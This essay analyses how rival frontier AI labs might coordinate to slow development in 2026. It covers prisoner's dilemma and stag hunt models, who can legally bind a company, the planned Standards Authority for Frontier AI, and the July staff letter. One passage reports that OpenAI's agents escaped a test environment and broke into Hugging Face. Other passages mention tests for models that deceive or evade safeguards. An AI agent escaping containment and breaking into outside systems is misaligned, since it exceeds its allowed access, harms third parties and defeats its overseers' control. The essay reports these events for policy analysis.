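# Coordination on the pace of AI between rival labs: what working groups below chief executive level can and cannot commit to

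## What pacing requires, and who can commit a company to it

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow, or how fast their developers release them. The few companies that build the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers or frontier labs, and include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter asking for tools to control the pace. In September, lab chief executives endorsed a slower pace, and news reports revealed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a common body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

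Staff of rival companies can start drafting common positions on pace in an informal working group before any chief executive has approved anything. Such a group has no charter, no legal personality and no power over its members' employers. How much it can settle depends on what keeps a lab from slowing down alone, and on who has the authority to commit a company.

Pacing is milder than a pause. As Anthropic's chief executive describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Aligning a model means making its behaviour match what its developers intend.

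### Where a lab can slow down

A company can slow its pace by delaying the start of a training run, keeping a finished model out of the research that produces the next one, or withholding that model from its own staff or from customers.

Anthropic did some of each in the autumn of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company moved the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the release pause will last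 until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses. More than 100 further employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

These measures have different purposes. The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The evaluation nonprofit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A delay in release alone would leave much of that acceleration in place, because a company can still use an unreleased model to write code for the next one.

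They also differ in how easily a rival can check them. Anyone can see that a product has not launched, but training is harder to observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, calls training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Large runs do need a lot of computing hardware, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats that hardware's very specific supply chain as a source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain development. The brake most directly aimed at self-improvement, a rule about which researchers may use a model during its first fortnight, is among the hardest to verify from outside because it probably leaves no trace that a competitor could detect.

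### Why a lab fears slowing alone

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that labs could in theory slow down at any time, but list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

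Anthropic's June essay adds a safety argument to the commercial one. If one careful lab stops, the main effect may be to change which lab leads, and everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. A joint slowdown has a related weakness, because a developer that secretly continues while the others stop could take the lead.

The 2023 call for a pause in training is often cited here, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow. That may be right, but Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause at that time because the models were too weak to teach researchers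 much about alignment. A lab that sees no use for the extra time will decline to pause even if it is confident that its rivals would.

Labs do sometimes slow down alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Anthropic measures are a second case. Both slowdowns are modest. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before new models work on their successors, but his own company adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times interprets the gap as a sign of investor and competitive pressure. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow longer, which is compatible with that interpretation.

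### A two-lab example

An invented example shows what would have to change. Labs A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both profit and safety.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI development has this structure, because a lab may capture the market if it accelerates while others hold back, and becomes obsolete if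 it holds back while others accelerate.

If a lab caught racing is fined F, measured in the same units as the payoffs, and the chance of detection is p, the fine lowers the average payoff from racing by pF. Racing was ahead by exactly 1 in both columns, so holding back becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once pF is above 1. A fine of 5 is enough if the chance of detection is one in four (pF = 1.25), but not if it is one in ten (pF = 0.5).

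There is another way out, which needs no fine. Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and leave everything else as it was. If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1). But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (3 against 2.5). A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. Write q for the probability, in A's estimation, that B holds back:

- Holding back gives A 3q + 1(1 − q), which is 1 + 2q.
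- Racing gives A 2.5q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + 0.5q.

Holding back is better when 1.5q is greater than 1, that is, when q is above 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. If both labs are more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back, both do, and neither has a reason to cheat. If they are less confident, both race, even though neither wants to.

One reason racing alone might be worth so much less is that the rival may notice and respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the chance that opponents race too, and is therefore a worse bet than the usual matrix implies. In the original table, if B discovers A's racing a quarter of the way through the period and starts racing as well, and payoffs build up evenly over time, A gets 4 for a quarter of the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5. B's payoff from having trusted A also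 rises, from 1 to 1.75, which lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/3. Early detection therefore helps a lot even when nobody can impose a fine. The calculation assumes that a short head start gives no permanent advantage, which many people in the labs doubt.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a milder pressure in the same direction. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would make holding back less of a disadvantage and racing less attractive. But the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, without figures, and it is hard to tell whether the effect extends to something as expensive as a delayed training run.

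The example also assumes that both labs prefer joint restraint to a joint race, which may not be true. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Unsafe choices also carry an accumulating risk of losing everything, which can make racing the worse option. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Joint restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the risk of loss exceeds about 13%. Executives who think the risk is well below the equivalent threshold for their own companies would want to race even if they could trust their rival completely.

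Staff talks can change some of these quantities. Their most direct effect is on q, since people who compare plans and definitions learn what the other side is likely to do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Staff can affect executives' estimates of the danger by sharing what they know about incidents. They can't impose F, and although they can design an inspection scheme that would raise p, somebody more senior has to let the inspectors in.

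The subject of the talks also matters, because a group choosing a common test has an easier job than one trying to delay a training run. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that turns AI safety problems into game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, and standard-setting as coordination games, where the main difficulty is getting everyone to pick the same option.

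Talks can raise q only so far, because the people talking may not control what their company does. Suppose A is 50% confident that B will hold back, and B's staff then agree to a draft waiting period. Staff at a lab that will honour the draft might agree nine times in ten. Staff at a lab that will race might still agree six times in ten, since agreeing does not commit their employer to anything. A's confidence should then rise only to 60%, short of the two-thirds it needs. Now suppose B's chief executive signs the same text. If the chief executive of a lab that will honour it would sign nine times in ten, and the chief executive of a lab that intends to race only three times in ten, A's confidence should rise to 75%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why sign-off, meaning approval by someone entitled to bind the company, is stronger evidence than agreement to the same text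 by a policy team.

### Who can speak for a company

An ordinary employee speaks only for themselves unless the company has arranged otherwise. The July letter carries a notice that its signatories' comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. Although Amodei also signed the letter, Anthropic announced its support separately, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi. The statement made the letter's request a company position but did not commit Anthropic to slow anything down.

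A policy lead can usually explain the company's current position, exchange drafts and recommend a text to the executives. The chief executive runs the business day to day and can normally decide when a training run starts, as Amodei did, and reverse that decision. The board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive and can reserve large decisions for itself. The boundaries vary with each company's internal rules, which outsiders rarely see in full.

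Broadly, American law uses three ideas to decide whether someone has bound a company to an agreement. The first is actual authority, which is the power a company has given someone, either explicitly or because the job plainly requires it. A policy lead told to negotiate a draft has actual authority to negotiate, but that job doesn't imply the power to postpone the company's next model.

Under apparent authority, a company can be bound by a representative who lacked permission if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe otherwise. Suppose lab A's chief executive tells lab B that A's policy lead "will settle the terms", and the policy lead signs an inspection agreement that A's internal rules reserve for the board. B has a fair argument that A must honour it. The policy lead's own assurances would not be enough, because the belief has to come from something the company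 said or did. The usual protection is a line on every draft stating that it needs executive approval, which makes it hard for a rival to argue that it thought the deal was done.

Ratification is later approval that turns what staff agreed into the company's own commitment. In the strict legal sense, it applies when someone acted for the company without authority. If the company accepts the act knowing the important facts, the law generally treats the act as authorised from the start. The company must accept the whole deal, including its burdens. It can also ratify by conduct, for instance by knowingly keeping the benefits of a deal. If staff produced only a draft, there is no earlier deal to ratify, so the commitment begins on the day the company adopts the text.

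This partly explains why policy staff would negotiate before their executives have approved anything. They can find out whether an acceptable text exists while the company remains free to refuse it. A chief executive who opened the same conversation would send a signal from the first meeting. The rival also knows that the company can refuse what its staff negotiate, so it gives their agreement less weight.

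### What the talks can produce

The possible results differ in who has to approve them and in what happens to a company that ignores them. From weakest to strongest:

| Output | Whose approval it needs | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The staff who use it | Confusion |
| Draft standard | Staff with permission to negotiate | Nothing, until the company adopts it |
| Public pledge | Usually the chief executive | Lost trust, and possible legal claims if the pledge misled customers or investors |
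| Contract | An officer with power to sign, and the board for large matters | Damages or a court order |
| Legal duty | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one | The penalties that the law sets |

Shared vocabulary is more useful than its place at the bottom suggests, because two labs cannot compare waiting periods until they agree on which models count as frontier models and when training ends. A draft standard can go further and set out the terms that Anthropic's June essay says any credible pause must specify: what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

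How firmly a public pledge commits a company depends largely on its wording. In the same essay, Anthropic made a conditional forecast of its own behaviour. It wrote that if verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September Amodei used firmer language, saying that Anthropic was committing unilaterally to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. The general endorsements that month were looser. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts the four biggest labs as backing slower development within nine hours of one another, but such endorsements set no date or threshold that anyone could later check.

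A contract could supply both. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models once they are notified. They resume after dealing with the danger and meeting defined safety thresholds. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a stronger version, the labs sign a formal pausing agreement. Firmer commitments between competitors carry more antitrust risk, though Felstead thinks a statute requiring the pause would largely remove this problem.

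A statute is also the most dependable source of the fine in the two-lab example, because it applies even to labs that never joined the talks. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Constantin, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, well before any release. Staff from several labs could draft workable definitions for such a law, but lawmakers would not have to use them.

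## The 2026 talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on a standards authority

By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a working group designing a common standards body for frontier AI. The idea came from a chief executive rather than policy staff, but no public report shows that any of the three companies had approved a text, and the body's powers were still largely undecided.

### From a public proposal to a private plan

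On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body for the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would voluntarily share the model up to 30 days before release. Testers would then look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the US market. The labs would help write the early tests, but the body would later write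 its own and keep them secret so that labs could not tune their models to pass.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the leaders of other labs before he published his proposal, and he wanted the body to be running by the end of the year. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who welcomed the idea. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan within the administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body under that plan.

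The Trump administration drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such an organisation is funded by industry, sets rules for its members and can discipline them. Progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August, when *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) covered the draft.

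Accounts of the reason differ. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), citing Business Insider, describes milder opposition from Zuckerberg. When Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August, he raised objections and asked for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to scrap the plan. These explanations are compatible, since the two executives' objections could have reduced support for the order in the White House, but the phone call alone is weak evidence that Zuckerberg stopped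 it.

The administration remained interested in the subject. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported on 17 September that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to work on possible guardrails. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, adds that industry would have run the regulator under both models then being considered. So even a successful order would probably have put a federal supervisor above an industry body, a weaker arrangement than the federal agency Amodei wanted.

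The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three labs held discussions before 12 September, when Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Hassabis's July essay spurred the talks. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that originated with Hassabis (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

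Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

At the start of December 2026, that launch window had only just opened. The September reports describe no charter, signed agreement or appointed chief executive, so SAFA is best treated as a plan under discussion until the companies announce something of the kind. The details are also less well supported than the amount of coverage suggests. OpenAI has confirmed the talks on the record, but the name, the functions and the candidates for senior posts come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, whose full articles are paywalled. The Chinese summaries that carry most of the detail repeat its report without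 independently confirming it.

### What the authority would do

李 lists four planned functions, and 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese summary, has much the same list.

| Planned function | What it would involve | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting pre-release testing | Outside testers examine a model before its developer deploys it | Could delay a release |
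| Incident reporting | Common rules for how labs report safety and security incidents | None directly |
| Putting earlier pledges into practice | Concrete standards for promises that labs have already made | Depends on the pledge |
| Qualifying auditors | Criteria for the people and firms that audit models and labs | None directly |

The 30-day pre-release review in Hassabis's proposal might slow a lab down a little. A lab that normally needs 45 days to get a new model ready for customers can give it to the testers on day 15 and lose no time, while one that needs 20 days has to wait another ten. In both cases the lab's own researchers can use the model from the first day, so the review does not slow recursive self-improvement.

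Putting earlier pledges into practice has more potential. In Seoul in 2024, for instance, a group of companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. A common definition of those thresholds would slow any lab that honoured it. But the accounts of SAFA do not specify which pledges it would cover, and a group could easily start with less demanding promises, such as publishing technical details of each model.

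Hassabis's essay said the framework could become stricter if the situation demanded it, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". SAFA's reported functions include nothing like this. The labs may have dropped or postponed the idea, or they may be discussing it without reporters knowing. One plausible reason for dropping it is that Hassabis had a federally overseen body in mind, and an agreement among competitors to slow down carries much more legal risk without government involvement.

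International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggests that the new body could set checkpoints for developers to meet as their models become more powerful. Such checkpoints would limit the pace of development, but the idea is the outlet's own speculation and seems to draw more on Amodei's essay than on anything the working group had planned.

As reported, SAFA would not itself limit pace. In terms of the two-lab example, qualified auditors and common incident reports would raise p, the chance of detecting a lab that races, but only if the auditors could examine training and internal use as well as finished products. SAFA as reported has no equivalent of F, the fine.

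### What the working group had not settled

SAFA would overlap most with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Department of Commerce office that already does some testing of frontier models. According to 李, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the testing that frontier models increasingly need, and some wanted to supplement its tests. Nobody had decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the testing.

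The doubts about CAISI are understandable. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that observers believed the centre had lost influence in power struggles within the administration. A private body could offer more stability and better pay, but it could less easily replace CAISI's national security work, for which Hassabis himself wanted help from federal agencies and the national laboratories.

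The definition of a frontier model was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and in Hassabis's version of the idea, the body would update its thresholds as AI improves. Suppose it raises the threshold from a score of 100 this year to 120 next year because the best models have improved. A model that scores 110 next year will be exempt, although it is more capable than one that scored 100 this year and needed testing. If the danger depends on what a model can do rather than its rank among its contemporaries, the threshold should stay fixed and more models should need testing as AI improves. That would mean more work for the testers and a burden on many more companies.

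Membership depends partly on this choice. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they reached the threshold. It remained undecided how a company would join and whether non-members would have any duty to submit their models.

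Enforcement was the biggest gap. Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. In Hassabis's plan, the voluntary stage would lead to a mandatory one in which a model that failed testing would be barred from the US market, but only a government can impose that ban. Kahn explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. A private SAFA would have to get its powers from contracts with its members. It could perhaps publish a failed test or expel a company, but a developer that had never joined would have no obligations to it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a similar concern about the July proposal, saying it needed a clear and precise roadmap from a voluntary system to a mandatory one.

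A lab that joins SAFA might still control what SAFA sees. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that labs now give evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. They propose tying each lab's multi-year funding to guaranteed access, including to undeployed internal systems, so that a lab cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access. That condition would matter a great deal for pacing, but only people with authority over a lab's money and models could agree to it.

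### Who sat in the working group

The public accounts do not name any members of the working group or specify whether they were policy staff, lawyers, researchers or executives. They also omit how many people each lab sent and what those people were allowed to concede.

The evidence about what the leaders knew is better. Hassabis wrote the proposal and discussed it with other lab leaders before July. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic、OpenAI和谷歌讨论合作成立AI行业标准机构*, Altman told an all-staff meeting that he supported a body for testing and auditing AI, and that the main labs would have to create it themselves if the US government did not back one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed OpenAI's part in the talks, according to 金融界.

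The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent" in July. Amodei's September essay asked for the kind of coordination that the working group was already discussing. He very likely knew about the talks, but no public account establishes that he did. At Google, Hassabis runs the AI lab and not the whole company, so his support does not show that Google's chief executive or board had agreed to anything.

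李 reports that the working group discussed several people for senior posts at SAFA, among them Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 also lists Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers. The Information tagged its original article with the names of Krishnan, Rice, Prabhakar and Christiano, which supports those four names on the list.

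The accounts differ on how far the search had gone. According to 李, the group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. 金融界 reports that the three companies had already approached Krishnan, who had left the White House only in June, about becoming chief executive. If that report is right, the group was authorised to do more than exchange drafts, since staff would be unlikely to approach someone so prominent on behalf of three companies without senior approval.

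The record is therefore more consistent with leaders having endorsed the goal and let staff work out terms than with the group having acted without executive approval. It is not known whether any leader had set limits for the staff in advance or had seen a draft, and no public account mentions sign-off on one.

### Why staff might negotiate first

The political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* helps to explain why the leaders might not have met and settled the matter themselves, even if they already liked the idea. It describes negotiation at two levels. At one level, negotiators seek a tentative agreement with each other. At the other, each negotiator's own side decides whether to ratify it. Putnam called the set of agreements a side would ratify its win-set, and a deal can succeed only if it lies in every side's win-set.

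Putnam was writing about international diplomacy, in which a government negotiates and, for instance, a legislature ratifies. In the labs, staff negotiate and the chief executive or the board ratifies, with investors and employees trying to influence them. The logic carries over fairly well. Suppose three labs are discussing how many days to wait before a new model may help to build its successor, and their executives would accept the following (the numbers are invented):

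- Lab A: up to 30 days.
- Lab B: between 14 and 45 days, because a shorter wait would not be worth the trouble.
- Lab C: between 7 and 21 days.

All the labs would accept any wait between 14 and 21 days. A and B would accept a draft of 25 days, but C would reject it. No lab knows the others' limits at the start, but staff can find the overlap by exchanging drafts and checking informally with their own executives.

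Consulting the chief executives on a draft matters more as the number of labs grows. If each of three chief executives has an 80% chance of approving a draft, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three approve it is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If consultation raises each chance to 95%, the chance that all three approve rises to 86%. Their decisions are not actually independent, since an executive is more willing to sign when the others are signing, but a draft that ignores one executive's limits can still waste everyone's work.

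The July statements give a rough idea of what each lab would actually accept. Axios found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing of frontier models, and bodies that set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about who should hold the final power. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the first day. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman proposed a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. The three men agreed on almost all of SAFA's reported functions. The group left enforcement open, which is where they differed most.

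Putnam's account would predict this. A simpler explanation is that private companies cannot give themselves the powers of a federal agency or an international organisation, whatever their executives want. Contractual penalties would help distinguish the two explanations, because companies can agree to them without such powers. If the group wrote none, that would suggest that at least one lab's executives did not want them.

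There are several more specific reasons for letting staff go first, and the record supports some of them better than others.

The planned functions raise many technical questions, such as what qualifications an auditor needs, that chief executives are unlikely to work through in a meeting. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, so even specialists would have to work out what a passing score means. The need for expertise is a good reason to involve staff early. It does not explain why decisions on membership and enforcement should wait, because those are mainly about power and money, and further technical work will not resolve them.

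A draft that goes nowhere does less damage than a summit that collapses. A rough test of this came when the labs' first plan, for a body with federal oversight, stalled. They moved on to a private version within weeks, and no chief executive had to withdraw from a signed deal. The advantage shrank after 15 September because OpenAI had confirmed the talks and the press had a launch date, so a failure would be public whoever had negotiated.

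**Deniability** is the weakest of the reasons. Altman told all his staff that he supported the body, and OpenAI confirmed the talks a day after Gold's article appeared. The company's leaders would probably have done neither if they had wanted to be able to disown the talks. The discussions began quietly, so deniability may have mattered in August, but there is no public evidence that it did.

李 reports that after the draft order stalled, the White House told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved. If that is accurate, it probably best explains the working group's activity in September, because staff can deliver an agreed draft without committing their companies. It explains less well why the talks started, since Gold traces them to Hassabis's essay in July. The claim also rests on a second-hand account of what unnamed people told The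 Information. Even if officials did make the request, it would not necessarily protect the labs from competition law.

One reason to hold talks below chief executive level is to have drafts ready when leaders agree, and the timing here fits that reason well. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported his call for a slowdown. By 24 September SAFA had a provisional name, a list of functions and a list of candidates. Twelve days is not long for three rival companies to produce all that from scratch, so the earlier talks probably helped. Officials may also have done part of the work, since the draft executive order already described a self-regulatory organisation.

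On Putnam's account, sending people who cannot commit also creates two problems. First, a negotiator gains bargaining power from a boss who is hard to please. Lab C's staff can say that their chief executive will never go beyond 14 days, although the true limit is 21, and the others cannot check. All three labs then end up with the shortest wait that B would accept. Second, negotiators may agree in good faith and then fail to get the deal ratified, which Putnam called involuntary defection. To a rival, this can look the same as bad faith. Public endorsements by chief executives reduce both problems a little, because it is harder to claim that a leader will reject something the leader has just praised. But Altman and Hassabis have praised the idea of a standards body, which does not commit them to any particular number of days.

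### The cartel objection and the developers of open models

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company outside the talks, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a 13 September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would draft them, which companies would have a say and who would benefit.

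A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition with each other, for instance by fixing prices or restricting output. The planned functions do not fit that description very well. Common rules for reporting incidents do not restrict anyone's output, although an expensive testing requirement can keep small companies out of a market. A coordinated slowdown would fit much better, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less or to release products later, even if their motive was safety. The accusation that SAFA is a cartel therefore becomes more serious as SAFA becomes more useful for controlling the pace of AI development.

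Developers of open models have particular reasons to worry. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. 李 reports industry fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-model developers to take part in writing the standards. Open models are also harder to correct after release. A lab that discovers a flaw in a closed model can change it for every user at once, but the developer of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies. Testers might therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before an open release, which the developer could reasonably regard as a penalty for being open.

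The labs' best answer is in Hassabis's essay, which appeared two months before Gomez's post. Hassabis would exempt all models below the threshold, including those from start-ups and universities, and apply the same tests to open and closed frontier models. Any organisation could become a frontier lab by building a model that meets the criteria, and open-source representatives would sit on the board. Altman renewed his call for common standards on 14 September and named monopoly and loss of control as the two worst outcomes of AI, according to another article by 李.

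These assurances deal with the cost of the rules better than with Gomez's question about who writes them. An exempt company avoids the expense of testing for now, but it has no say in the standards that will apply to it if it catches up. Hassabis's proposal included seats for open-source representatives, but it is unclear whether SAFA would have them.

Leaving out open developers is also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's view of the danger. He told Axios that within 18 months the cyber capabilities now causing alarm, along with more serious biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. If he is right, a body that begins with three closed labs and has no power over anyone else will leave much of the danger unaddressed. The developers it leaves out would also catch up during any slowdown by the three labs.

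Starting small is practical because three companies can agree sooner than thirty and can invite the others once there is something to join. But by then the founders would have chosen the benchmarks and the auditors' qualifications, and newcomers would have little power to change them. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while the labs pay for shared testing equipment. A small coalition that included a research institution, a civil-society organisation and a neutral convener would draw up the design with the labs and the government. This would take longer, and the three labs would have to give up control of the draft before they knew what was in it.

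## The staff letter of July 2026 and the chief executives' statements of September

While the working group planned SAFA in private, staff and leaders of the same companies publicly asked for a way to slow frontier development, which was not among SAFA's reported functions. By early December, outside evaluators were working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic had delayed some of its own work, but no two labs had announced a shared limit on pace.

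### What the staff asked for

The staff letter appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories made one request, that Washington back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued in *Pacing the Frontier* that progress could soon outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

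The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and they proposed no date, threshold or design for the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. Some signatories wanted more than an option. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment published with the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must coordinate to slow the race. Both groups could sign because the letter left open when anyone should use the tools. The number of signatures therefore measures support for having the tools to slow down, and it is hard to tell how many signatories would have used them that summer.

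The staff letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They worked mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Senior leaders signed the letter alongside staff, including Amodei and three chief scientists: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. People in these jobs have far more influence over when a model starts training than a policy lead does. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, which required little of them because the request was addressed to the government.

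### What a personal signature does

Before the letter, a researcher worried about the speed of progress might have guessed that people at a rival lab were worried too. Afterwards, they could look up each other's names among the signatories. Schulman had hoped the letter would create this common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact and knows that everyone else knows it. This makes drafting easier, because a policy lead at OpenAI who raises waiting periods with Anthropic has less reason to fear looking naive or disloyal when OpenAI's own chief scientist has signed.

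How much a signature reveals depends partly on the risk the signer took. Signing is fairly safe at a company that endorses the letter and probably riskier at one that does not.

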